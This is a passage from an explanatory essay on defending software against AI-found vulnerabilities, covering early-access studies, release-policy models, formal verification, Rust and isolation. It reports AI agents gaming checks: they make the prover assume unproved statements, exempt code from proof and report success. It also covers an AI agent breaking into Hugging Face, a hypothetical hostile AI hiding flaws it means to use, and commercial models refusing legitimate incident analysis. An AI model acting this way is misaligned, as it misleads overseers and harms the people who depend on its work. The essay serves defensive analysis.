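Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means that access raised disclosures by about 120%. The Glasswing firms had each averaged 29 disclosures a month, so this is about 36 more per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the firms were not just publishing trivial crashes. Disclosures of flaws that attackers could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled, as did those of missing permission checks and other weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm.

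Other versions of the comparison give smaller effects. The percentages below come from converting his estimates.

| Comparison | Effect on disclosures |
|---|---|
| With Chinese firms, to September 2026 | +119% |
| The same, separating out Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| With 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% |
| With Chinese firms, for a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

Part of the 119% may come from Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model that Anthropic released two months before Glasswing and that Chinese firms also could not use. The second row separates the two models' effects only roughly, because it attributes March to Opus 4.6 even though the launch partners were already using Mythos that month. The third row ends in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in June. Compared with the Chinese firms, the increase was also modest in the first two months, and most of the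 growth came later. The pretend launch showed no effect, which suggests that the two groups had not already been diverging.

Records of who found each flaw give more direct evidence. The average Glasswing firm went from finding about 4 vulnerabilities a month internally to finding 32. But reports from outsiders also rose, from about 18 a month to 54, and most outsiders did not have Mythos. Public AI models probably explain some of that increase. Internal finds account for only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths on a broader definition.

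Experienced outside researchers shifted their attention from the Glasswing firms' code to other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found flaws in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether. The tripling of outside reports came mostly from newcomers. Some of the drop in experienced researchers' reports may have started before the launch. If the rest was a response to Glasswing, the project indirectly helped firms that had no access.

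### Why repair looked no slower

The Glasswing firms repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, even though the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports were falling far behind. Mosk measured this using flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' findings to software makers and records the dates. The Glasswing firms may have become faster relative to other makers, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, shipping fixes a median of one day after a flaw in a Glasswing firm's code became public.

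Both results can be true, because large firms have paid repair staff and Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. Flaws still waiting in private queues were left out, and those queues may be long. Within weeks of the launch, Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, and at that rate 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months to publish. The comparison is rough, because there were roughly 50 partners and one advisory can cover several flaws, but it suggests that these firms also found flaws much faster than they could repair them.

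### Whether attackers had fewer flaws to use

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them.

The share of flaws that were exploited fell, but the number did not change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws a month, counting those exploited within three months. If attackers exploit 6 out of 400 flaws one month and 6 out of 800 the next, the share halves even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk therefore attributes the lower share to dilution and calls it suggestive. The comparison with Chinese firms is also fragile, because evidence of attacks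 on their products usually takes months to appear. Only eight of their vulnerabilities in the sample showed signs of exploitation within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms.

Early access may still have prevented attacks that would have come later. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so removing hidden flaws would reduce attacks only after a delay. Attackers exploited about four zero-days a month across all the Glasswing firms, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. The estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

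Publishing many more flaws did not cause a visible wave of attacks. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, and the extra flaws scored no lower than earlier ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be attacked. Attackers apparently had more usable flaws than they had time to exploit, a limit that might not apply to a hostile AI.

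The study doesn't show how secure the Glasswing firms became, because Mosk can see the flaws that firms disclosed but not how many remain or whether customers installed the patches. Anthropic also chose firms with unusually large security teams, and these firms may have been about to find more flaws anyway. Finally, the study compares defenders with a strong model to defenders with weaker ones at a time when attackers did not have Mythos, so it provides little evidence about how a weak defender would do against a strong attacker.

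### A game in which the AI company moves first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between defenders and attackers. An AI company with a new model decides whether to release it to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or keep it from both. The defender and attacker then race over one or more flaws. Each side gets one action a week, and the chance that the action succeeds depends on which model that side has.

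The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. After that, one-ninth of all machines install it each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each week the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of unpatched machines.

If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, and the average time for a series of steps is the sum of these values. For Mythos, the estimated weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. An attacker with Mythos therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks on average. The table uses these figures and the lower ones for Claude Opus 4.6, and allows one week for releasing the patch. The attacker's column leaves out the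 possibility of learning about the flaw from the patch.

| Who has Mythos | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender saves 3. With early access, the defender releases the patch first on average, although full installation takes another nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the capability gap between the two sides matters more than either side's capability. In their calculations, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 a week as both sides advanced from GPT-4o to Mythos, while the defender's overall losses barely changed. Giving Mythos to the defender alone cut attacks to 0.26 a week and reduced losses by more than a quarter.

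They attribute the attacker's larger speed-up to the defender's longer series of steps. Length alone cannot be the reason, because doubling the speed of every step would halve the total time for both sides. The attacker gains more because the estimated chance of writing an exploit nearly doubled between the two models, while the chances of patching and testing successfully rose by less than a third. No model shortens the time it takes to install a patch, so a faster attacker has more of that time to use the exploit.

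Those chances are estimates by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had the model play five security experts, gave them benchmark results, and asked each to estimate the weekly rates. For each step from one model to the next, they allowed for error by drawing 150 sets of rates from the spread of the answers. Early access was the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

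Those percentages are not the probability that early access works. Five roles played by one language model may share the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty could be much wider than the spread of their answers. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose how much each week of delay costs the company, and they picked a value that makes some delay worthwhile but not endless delay. In their game, the attacker cannot get the new model, or anything equal to it, until the company releases it, which nearly guarantees that a head start helps the defender. The best length for the head start is even less certain, since it was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two.

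### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) does not assume that attackers must wait for access. The paper is about whether a company should release a model's weights, but its reasoning applies to any restricted model. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer usually can't do any of these, so withholding the model could delay defenders more than attackers.

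In the paper's main example, skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for the restricted model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so releasing the model would give it to the remaining 39% and 50%. But the release would help unskilled attackers most, because they have almost no chance of finding a substitute. Safeguards on the released model could deter many unskilled attackers, though experts can remove them.

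For a head start to work, the defender has to deploy its protection before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With the example's figures (*μ* = 2.5, an average of about five months, and *λ* = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the same head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps because the probability can never exceed one in nine. Commey therefore argues that companies should tie the length of a head start to milestones such as tested patches. Glasswing's unrepaired flaws are a reason to take that argument seriously.

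In the model, the best release policy depends on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing weights with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for permanent control to 32%.

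### The case against choosing who gets access

Glasswing gave the model only to chosen defenders, excluding most independent researchers and every Chinese and Russian firm. The Chinese firms in Mosk's comparison include Tenda and TOTOLINK, and attackers use flaws in their routers to build large networks of infected devices. Attackers can use those networks against people anywhere, so slower repair in China may also harm the countries whose firms got the model.

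Restrictions can hamper even defenders who have an account, and in an emergency a weaker model they control can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that when the security team tried to analyse over 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

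Early access also creates a risk of leaks, because every organisation with access to the model is another place from which attackers could steal it. Human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about Mythos before the launch, though not the model itself, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently, the chance of at least one would be 6% with 12 members and 63% with 200. Giving more defenders access therefore makes their head start less secure. A stolen list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to attackers, even those without AI.

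The company's interests may not match the public's either. Commey points out that restricted access protects a company's revenue whether or not it improves security, so a company might restrict a model for longer than it should. It might also release a model too early in order to win customers, while others are harmed by misuse.

The main argument for restriction is that immediate release would have given attackers Mythos while almost everyone's software still contained the flaws it could find. Simon Willison, a software developer who did not have access, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". That seems right for the first few months. Restriction becomes harder to defend as substitutes spread, because it holds back fewer attackers while still denying Mythos to excluded defenders.

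### Training defenders' own attackers

Defenders who do not want to depend on a company's invitation for early access could build their own AI agents that can hack. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that they must. Criminals can profit from an agent that usually fails, because trying thousands of targets costs little, and they can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Defenders who build only models that refuse to attack would struggle to predict which flaws attackers will use and how.

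One proposal is to train agents in cyber ranges, which are copies of real systems cut off from the internet. Cyber ranges suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Developers would keep the strongest agents inside the ranges and record everything they did. They would then use those records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release these separate agents to everyone.

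A defender could use this approach to make a trusted but weaker general model much better at searching for vulnerabilities. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that good records of real attacks are scarce, that current agents handle specialist security tools poorly, and that keeping the finished agents away from criminals would be hard. They divide agents into attackers and defenders, but the two overlap more than this division suggests, because an agent that finds and explains flaws for a maintainer produces most of what an attacker needs to exploit them. Models can also gain this ability without special training. Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently.

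### When the stronger model is the attacker

All these schemes assume that people control the strongest model and can decide who uses it first. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this assumption can fail. Commey reports that OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model it was running in security tests with reduced safeguards. The model attacked before its release, so no defender outside the company had early access to it.

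A hostile AI would be worse because it would have no reason to give defenders its full ability first. If they asked it to search their code, it could report some real flaws and leave out the ones it meant to use. Defenders could check the flaws it reported, but they would learn of the others only if another model found them. Withholding the AI from the public would not help either, because the attacker would be the AI itself, which already has the ability. Commey considers a similar case, in which a hostile state already has an equal model. Restricting access then takes nothing from the state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so only preventing misuse by others can justify it.

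Early access can still help if a company gives defenders each model it has reason to trust, and time to find and fix flaws with it, before training or running a stronger one. If the stronger model turned out to be hostile, defenders would already have fixed the flaws that the trusted model could find. The hostile model could still exploit any that the trusted model missed. Mythos, for example, found 271 flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had already searched the code.

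## Proofs, memory-safe languages and isolation

The defences described so far mostly depend on somebody finding each flaw, but the three in this section do not. A mathematical proof can show that a program never does some forbidden thing, whatever input it gets. A memory-safe language stops a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. Isolation leaves a program's flaws in place but limits what an attacker can do with them.

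In the example with 1,000 flaws, the defender's AI could never find the hardest 100. If 70 of those were memory errors, rewriting the program in a memory-safe language would remove all 70, even though nobody knew where they were.

### How formal verification works

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For Lantern, the specification might require that copying a caption never writes outside the 256 bytes set aside for it. Somebody then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input. A program called a checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

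Suppose a new version of Lantern accepts captions in several pieces, and the file gives the length of each piece.

```c
unsigned written = 0, left = 256;
while (more_pieces(file)) {
    unsigned n = next_length(file);      /* the file's maker chooses this */
    if (n > left) n = left;
    copy_piece(box + written, file, n);  /* copies n bytes */
    written = written + n;
    left = left - n;
}
```

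The proof depends on an invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here, it is that `written` plus `left` equals 256. This is true on the first pass because `written` starts at 0 and `left` starts at 256. Each pass adds *n* to `written` and subtracts *n* from `left`, so the sum stays the same. The copy is safe because *n* is never more than `left`, so `written` plus *n*, where the copy ends, is never more than 256.

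This short argument covers every file, with any number of pieces of any length. No file can make this loop write past byte 256, so an attacker could never find one, even with the best AI and unlimited time. If the programmer had left out the line that limits *n*, no valid proof would exist, and a sound checker would reject any attempted proof.

The invariant is easy to find here, but finding the right ones for a large program can be the hardest part of the work. Checking them is still mechanical, so a weak AI, or a simple program with no AI, can check a proof that it could not have written. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system in which code arrives with a proof that it is safe. The user has to trust only the definition of safety and a checker written in C, whose machine code is short enough for a person to examine.

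Defenders could even use an AI they distrust if they asked it for a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. They can't rely on a hostile AI's list of flaws, but they could check the proof without knowing the AI's motives, as long as they understood the specification themselves. They would also need the whole proof. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) explains that some systems save every step so that sceptics can use their own checkers, while others save memory by keeping only the results and relying on a trusted core.

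### Trials of verified software

The best comparison of verified and ordinary software comes from compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and turned others into incorrect machine code without warning.

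One of the compilers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers tested it for about six years of processor time. *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes them as saying that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in every other compiler. The bugs they did find were in its unverified front end. This is strong evidence that verification prevents bugs, because the same tool tested verified and unverified code, though random testing is a weaker attack than a search by a capable AI.

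seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and communicate with one another. Its designers proved that its code meets its specification and keeps programs apart. DARPA used it in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which tested verified software first on a small quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes what happened to an unprotected quadcopter. A red team, meaning hackers hired to attack it, got in through a flaw in its video camera, replaced the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it to their own base.

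According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the red team had six weeks with the protected helicopter and more access to its network than real attackers could expect, but could not disrupt its operation. In August 2021, DARPA took the protected quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they also failed.

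These attackers were human, so their failure is only weak evidence that a much stronger AI would fail too. Against such an AI, the defender has to rely on the proof, which applies to any attacker. The trials are useful mainly because they tested whether the proof's assumptions held on a real machine.

In 2026, an AI attacked lean-zip, a verified compression library that other AIs had written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to write and check proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) says the project took about two months and 660 sessions with Claude Code. The library's main theorem states that compressing any data under a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

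For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author removed the proofs from lean-zip and pointed a Claude agent at the code without telling it that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105 million attempts in all, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found a way to crash its ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on.

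The main theorem probably contributed little to this result. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file that no normal compressor would make. Lean's language rules probably contributed more, because they prevent most memory errors in any Lean program.

### Proofs written by AI

People have verified little software because proofs took so much work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) notes that seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, and wrote more than 20 times as much proof as C code. The essay also describes a recent experiment in which several language models proved that a routine for decoding compressed files always builds its tables correctly. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although the models had to rewrite some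 of the routine first.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger project at the German security company secunet. GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption, secure web connections and a chat client. An automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 statements needed to verify it. Philipp chose the overall direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. One encryption module took about six hours of his time, compared with six weeks for a junior programmer who did similar work by hand. He estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but warns that the estimate rests on a single comparison.

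Most of this software is guaranteed only to be free of errors such as writing outside a buffer. That guarantee would be enough to rule out Lantern's caption flaw. Philipp also proved that the code computes the right answer, but only for a few parts, such as standard encryption routines whose mathematics is simple.

Verifying a whole project is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave AI agents 43 programs based on real projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. For each program, an agent had 90 minutes to write the missing code and prove that it met every specification.

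| Agent | Programs fully verified, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |

There were ten programs that no agent fully verified, even in a second version of the test that supplied the code. At its highest effort, GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications. Within a program, the specifications it failed to prove usually depended on a few shared invariants that it never found, so more attempts at the same proofs probably would not have helped.

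A weaker defender will therefore struggle to write difficult proofs. But the same model went from two programs to 27 with more effort, so computing power can sometimes make up for a lack of skill. The defender also knows a proof is finished when the checker accepts it, whereas there is no such signal that a search for flaws is complete.

Defenders probably don't need specialised models for this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex got better results than systems built specifically to write proofs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) took encryption code already in use, translated it into Lean automatically, and had AI provers help complete the proofs.

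The agents also cheat. In one of Philipp's early modules, the agent set the prover to assume any statements the agent could not prove, then reported success. After he banned this, it began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved at its highest effort, Ye and colleagues' grader rejected 14% because the model had cheated. A defender therefore has to check for hidden assumptions and exemptions as well as for a finished proof.

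### Memory-safe languages

Rust is a memory-safe language used for much of the same work as C. Its compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory and inserts checks for others. If Lantern were written in ordinary Rust, a 4,000-byte caption would at worst stop the program with an error instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. An attacker might still use the caption to crash the hospital's server, but couldn't use it to take control.

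Google's Android has the longest public record of a move to a memory-safe language. According to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, and from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. Google (2025) found a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. The Rust rate must be based on very few flaws, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the difference is clearly large.

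Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in safe languages. It left much of the old code in place and relied on people gradually finding and fixing its flaws. That makes sense against human attackers, because flaws that people have missed for years are usually hard to find. It is riskier against a stronger AI, because it can find such flaws, as Mythos did in Firefox.

Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. Lean (2026) attributes about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe code. A translator that marked everything as unsafe would produce Rust that compiled but was no safer than the original C. Google engineers are now using Lean to prove that some unsafe code follows the rules the compiler can't check.

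DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate old C code automatically into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* says TRACTOR combines language models with tools that analyse programs, and that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. Dan Wallach, TRACTOR's manager, told Hurley (2024) that organisations have far more old code than they can afford to rewrite by hand.

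AI agents already translate separate C programs of up to a few thousand lines into Rust reasonably well. Larger programs are harder because satisfying Rust's rules may mean reorganising how data moves through the whole program. Some agents have begun to translate interpreters, which are large programs that run other programs, with a person making only occasional design decisions.

A weaker AI can usefully translate code into a memory-safe language because the compiler rejects many of its mistakes, much as a proof checker rejects a bad proof. But the compiler doesn't check whether the new program behaves like the old one. Tests can reveal some differences, and *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work on testing equivalence at scale. If the AI left out a permission check that no test covered, the new program would compile and pass its tests but be less secure.

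Memory-safe languages don't prevent missing permission checks, weak encryption or passwords left in the code. Conduit had hundreds of security flaws even though it was written in TypeScript, which is memory-safe. However, weaker models find flaws of this kind fairly well, as the JavaScript results in HoF-Bench showed. Translating code into a memory-safe language may therefore help a weaker defender by removing many of the flaws its AI would miss, so that its AI can find a larger share of those that remain.

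### Isolation and least privilege

Isolation divides a system into parts and limits how they can affect one another. Under the principle of least privilege, each part gets only the access it needs. The hospital could run Lantern in a separate process that can read one scan and return a picture but can't use the network or open patient records. An attacker who exploited the caption flaw would then control only that process and would need another flaw to reach the records.

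Removing access can also protect against flaws that nobody has found. Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a flaw in an obscure messaging feature of the Linux kernel. Chrome never used the feature, but code inside its sandbox could reach it until Google blocked access. If Google had done so earlier, an attacker could not have used the flaw to escape the sandbox, even if nobody else had known about it.

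Another layer of defense can make a flaw harmless. Google found a memory error, similar to Lantern's caption flaw, in unsafe Rust code that reads AVIF images. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers couldn't have exploited it because of Scudo, Android's memory allocator, which detects many overflows.

Layers also weaken the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw. If a break-in requires a flaw in the image reader, another in the sandbox and a third in the kernel, the defender can stop it by removing any one of them. An attacker with a 10% chance of getting through each of three independent layers would have a 0.1% chance of getting through all three. A stronger attacker with a 90% chance at each layer would have a 73% chance, so ordinary layers help much less against it. If a proof makes one layer impossible to break, the chance is zero for both attackers.

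Strong AI can already chain flaws together in ways that layered defences are supposed to prevent. Fort summarises Anthropic's report that Mythos combined several flaws to take control of the Linux kernel and wrote exploits that escaped browser sandboxes. Researchers also used Mythos to help find two flaws in macOS and get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine, even though Apple's latest hardware protection against memory errors was switched on.

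The layers also have to be independent. A single kernel flaw may defeat two sandboxes that rely on the same kernel. A small verified kernel such as seL4 is therefore especially valuable, since it can keep large unverified programs apart. Philipp's chat client runs on a similar kernel, Muen, without an ordinary operating system underneath.

### What the proof does not cover

A proof covers only the properties in its specification. Lantern could meet its specification and still show one patient's caption on another patient's scan. In Philipp's project, the agent swapped two pieces of data while creating the keys for a secure connection. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered their order, and the mistake showed up only when the program couldn't exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used program. Ye and colleagues found several mistakes in their own code and specifications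 that human reviewers had missed.

A stronger attacker can think of more harmful things that the specification allows. But once the defender has added a missing requirement and proved that the code meets it, no attacker can exploit that gap. A weaker AI can help find missing requirements by testing the program against other software and comparing the specification with published standards. The defender may still never know whether the specification includes every requirement that matters.

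Proofs often leave out timing. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of a secret key is 1, an attacker can work out the key by timing many runs. Processors can leak information in similar ways. Spectre, a group of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, could expose a program's secrets even if its code had no errors. Philipp used two tools to look for timing differences, but they could detect only leaks that occurred during the tests. Stronger attackers can exploit smaller leaks and may discover kinds that nobody has thought to test for.

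Verified code also relies on unverified code. Philipp's proofs don't cover the parts that communicate with the network or produce random numbers, and an ordinary compiler could turn a correct program into faulty machine code. A verified compiler such as CompCert can remove much of the compiler risk for C programs. A stronger AI can still search the remaining unverified code and will find more flaws there, as the agent did in Lean's runtime. The defender's best response is to keep the amount of unverified code as small as possible.

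The checker may have errors too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two in its kernel, the core that decides whether a proof is valid. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make Lean accept false statements but, according to release notes from Lean (2026), did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs. The second error did affect it, as Lean (2026) acknowledged six days later. A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have the second error but had one of its own, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both errors. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, had passed both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda.

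Some proofs also rely on Lean's compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a careful user would have seen that this one relied on the compiler.

An honest prover is unlikely to trigger errors like these by accident, so they matter little for most verified software. They matter much more when defenders ask a hostile AI to write proofs, because the AI could look for an error in the checker and use it to get a flawed program accepted. This risk grows with the AI's strength. Defenders can reduce it by using several independent checkers and by saving the proofs to recheck after fixing an error. A small checker is also far easier to secure than all the software it protects.

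### Cost and old code

Even with AI, verified code can be slow and hard to change. ImperialViolet's decoder runs ten times slower than the standard one. In some of Ye and colleagues' tests, agents replaced efficient methods with simpler ones that were easier to prove correct, and changing one part of a program could break proofs elsewhere. A stronger attacker makes more software worth verifying, but it doesn't increase the work each proof takes. Better AI is reducing that work, and only the AI that writes the proofs has to improve.

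Old software that nobody will rewrite is harder to secure. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Mythos is probably weakest on industrial controls, medical devices and older embedded software, because they differ from most of the code it learned from. That gives them some protection for now, though less from attackers who know the field well. This protection will probably shrink as AI improves, and some of these devices can't be updated.

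The owner can still isolate such a device. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares the HACMS approach to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. A hospital could put an old scanner behind a small verified gateway that lets it send images to one server and do nothing else. Someone who took over the scanner could still falsify its images or stop it working, but would have to find another way to reach the patient records.

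## How far behind the defender's model can be

If a hostile AI started searching the world's software tomorrow, defenders would already have fixed some of the flaws it could find, but would find others only once their own models had caught up. The number of unfixed flaws at any moment depends on how quickly the attacker becomes able to find new ones, how much later the defender's model can find them too, and how long each fix takes to install.

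### A simple exposure calculation

The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose that progress in AI brings *f* more flaws in a large program within the attacker's reach each month. The defender's model can find the same flaws *L* months later, where *L* is the capability lag, and each fix takes another *R* months to write, release and install. Each flaw is then open for *L* + *R* months, so

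open flaws = *f* × (*L* + *R*)

or none if *L* + *R* is zero or less. The same arithmetic gives the number of patients in a hospital. If 20 arrive each day and each stays for eight days, 160 beds are full.

Suppose *f* is 20 flaws a month, about as many security flaws as Mozilla fixed in Firefox in a quiet month of 2025. Suppose *R* is 2 months, close to the 64 days between the discovery of Lantern's caption flaw and the installation of its fix. A defender six months behind then has 160 open flaws, and one with an equal model has 40. A defender three months ahead has none, because each fix is installed a month before the attacker can find the flaw.

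A weaker model also finds some flaws without waiting to catch up. If it finds a share *s* of them as soon as the attacker's model can, those are open for only *R* months, and the total becomes

open flaws = *f* × (*R* + (1 − *s*) × *L*)

With *s* at 0.7, the defender who is six months behind has 76 open flaws instead of 160. Even 76 may be too high, because defenders could have fixed the flaws that a weaker model can find earlier. If they had already installed fixes for all of those flaws, which make up 70% of the total, only the other six flaws a month would matter, and 48 would be open.

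| Lag in months | *s* = 0, *R* = 2 | *s* = 0.7, *R* = 2 | *s* = 0.7, *R* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 180 | 82 | 52 |
| 6 | 160 | 76 | 46 |
| 4 | 120 | 64 | 34 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *s* is 0.7, shortening the lag by a month removes six open flaws, while shortening repair and installation by a month removes 20. A defender whose weaker model already finds most flaws therefore gains much more from repairing flaws and installing the fixes faster than from getting a better model a little sooner.

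The formula also gives the longest lag a defender can afford. If the defender can live with *K* open flaws, then

longest lag = (*K* / *f* − *R*) / (1 − *s*)

With *K* at 60 and *s* at 0.7, the defender can be 3.3 months behind when fixes take two months, and 8.3 months behind when they take two weeks. But if even one open flaw is too many, the defender needs a head start at least as long as *R*.

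### What breaks the calculation

Flaws come within reach in bunches when a better model comes out, as 271 did in Firefox with Mythos. If 240 flaws came within reach on one day each year, the average would still be 20 a month, but a defender six months behind would have all 240 open for eight months and then none for four. An attacker who can choose when to strike would do so during those eight months.

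The formula also assumes that once the defender's model has caught up, the defender finds every flaw the attacker can. In DeepBinary, the same model kept finding different flaws when it searched Windows repeatedly, so an equal model may need many searches to find what the attacker found in one. If the defender never finds 5% of the flaws, each month adds one more that stays open for as long as the program is in use.

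The most serious simplification is in *R*, which treats repair as a fixed delay. If the maintainers can repair only 15 of each month's 20 flaws, the backlog grows by five a month whatever model they have. The time taken to install fixes also varies widely. IBM and Red Hat's half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party code implies that a flaw lasts about 17 months on average, if organisations remove the same share of the remaining flaws each day. With *R* at 17, even a defender with no lag would have 340 open flaws.

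A head start does not reduce the total to zero if attackers can learn about flaws from the fixes. Mozilla, for example, publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. According to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. In the Lantern example, 41 of the 64 days came after the fix was public. If every fix followed that timetable, a defender with a three-month head start would have about 27 flaws open to anyone who read the updates.

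Other assumptions make the defender's position look worse than it is. Even a strong attacking model needs time to search the code and write an exploit. If that took a month, 20 fewer flaws would be ready for use at any time. Mosk's study also suggests that attackers have so far left most usable flaws unexploited, though a hostile AI might not.

### How large the lag has been

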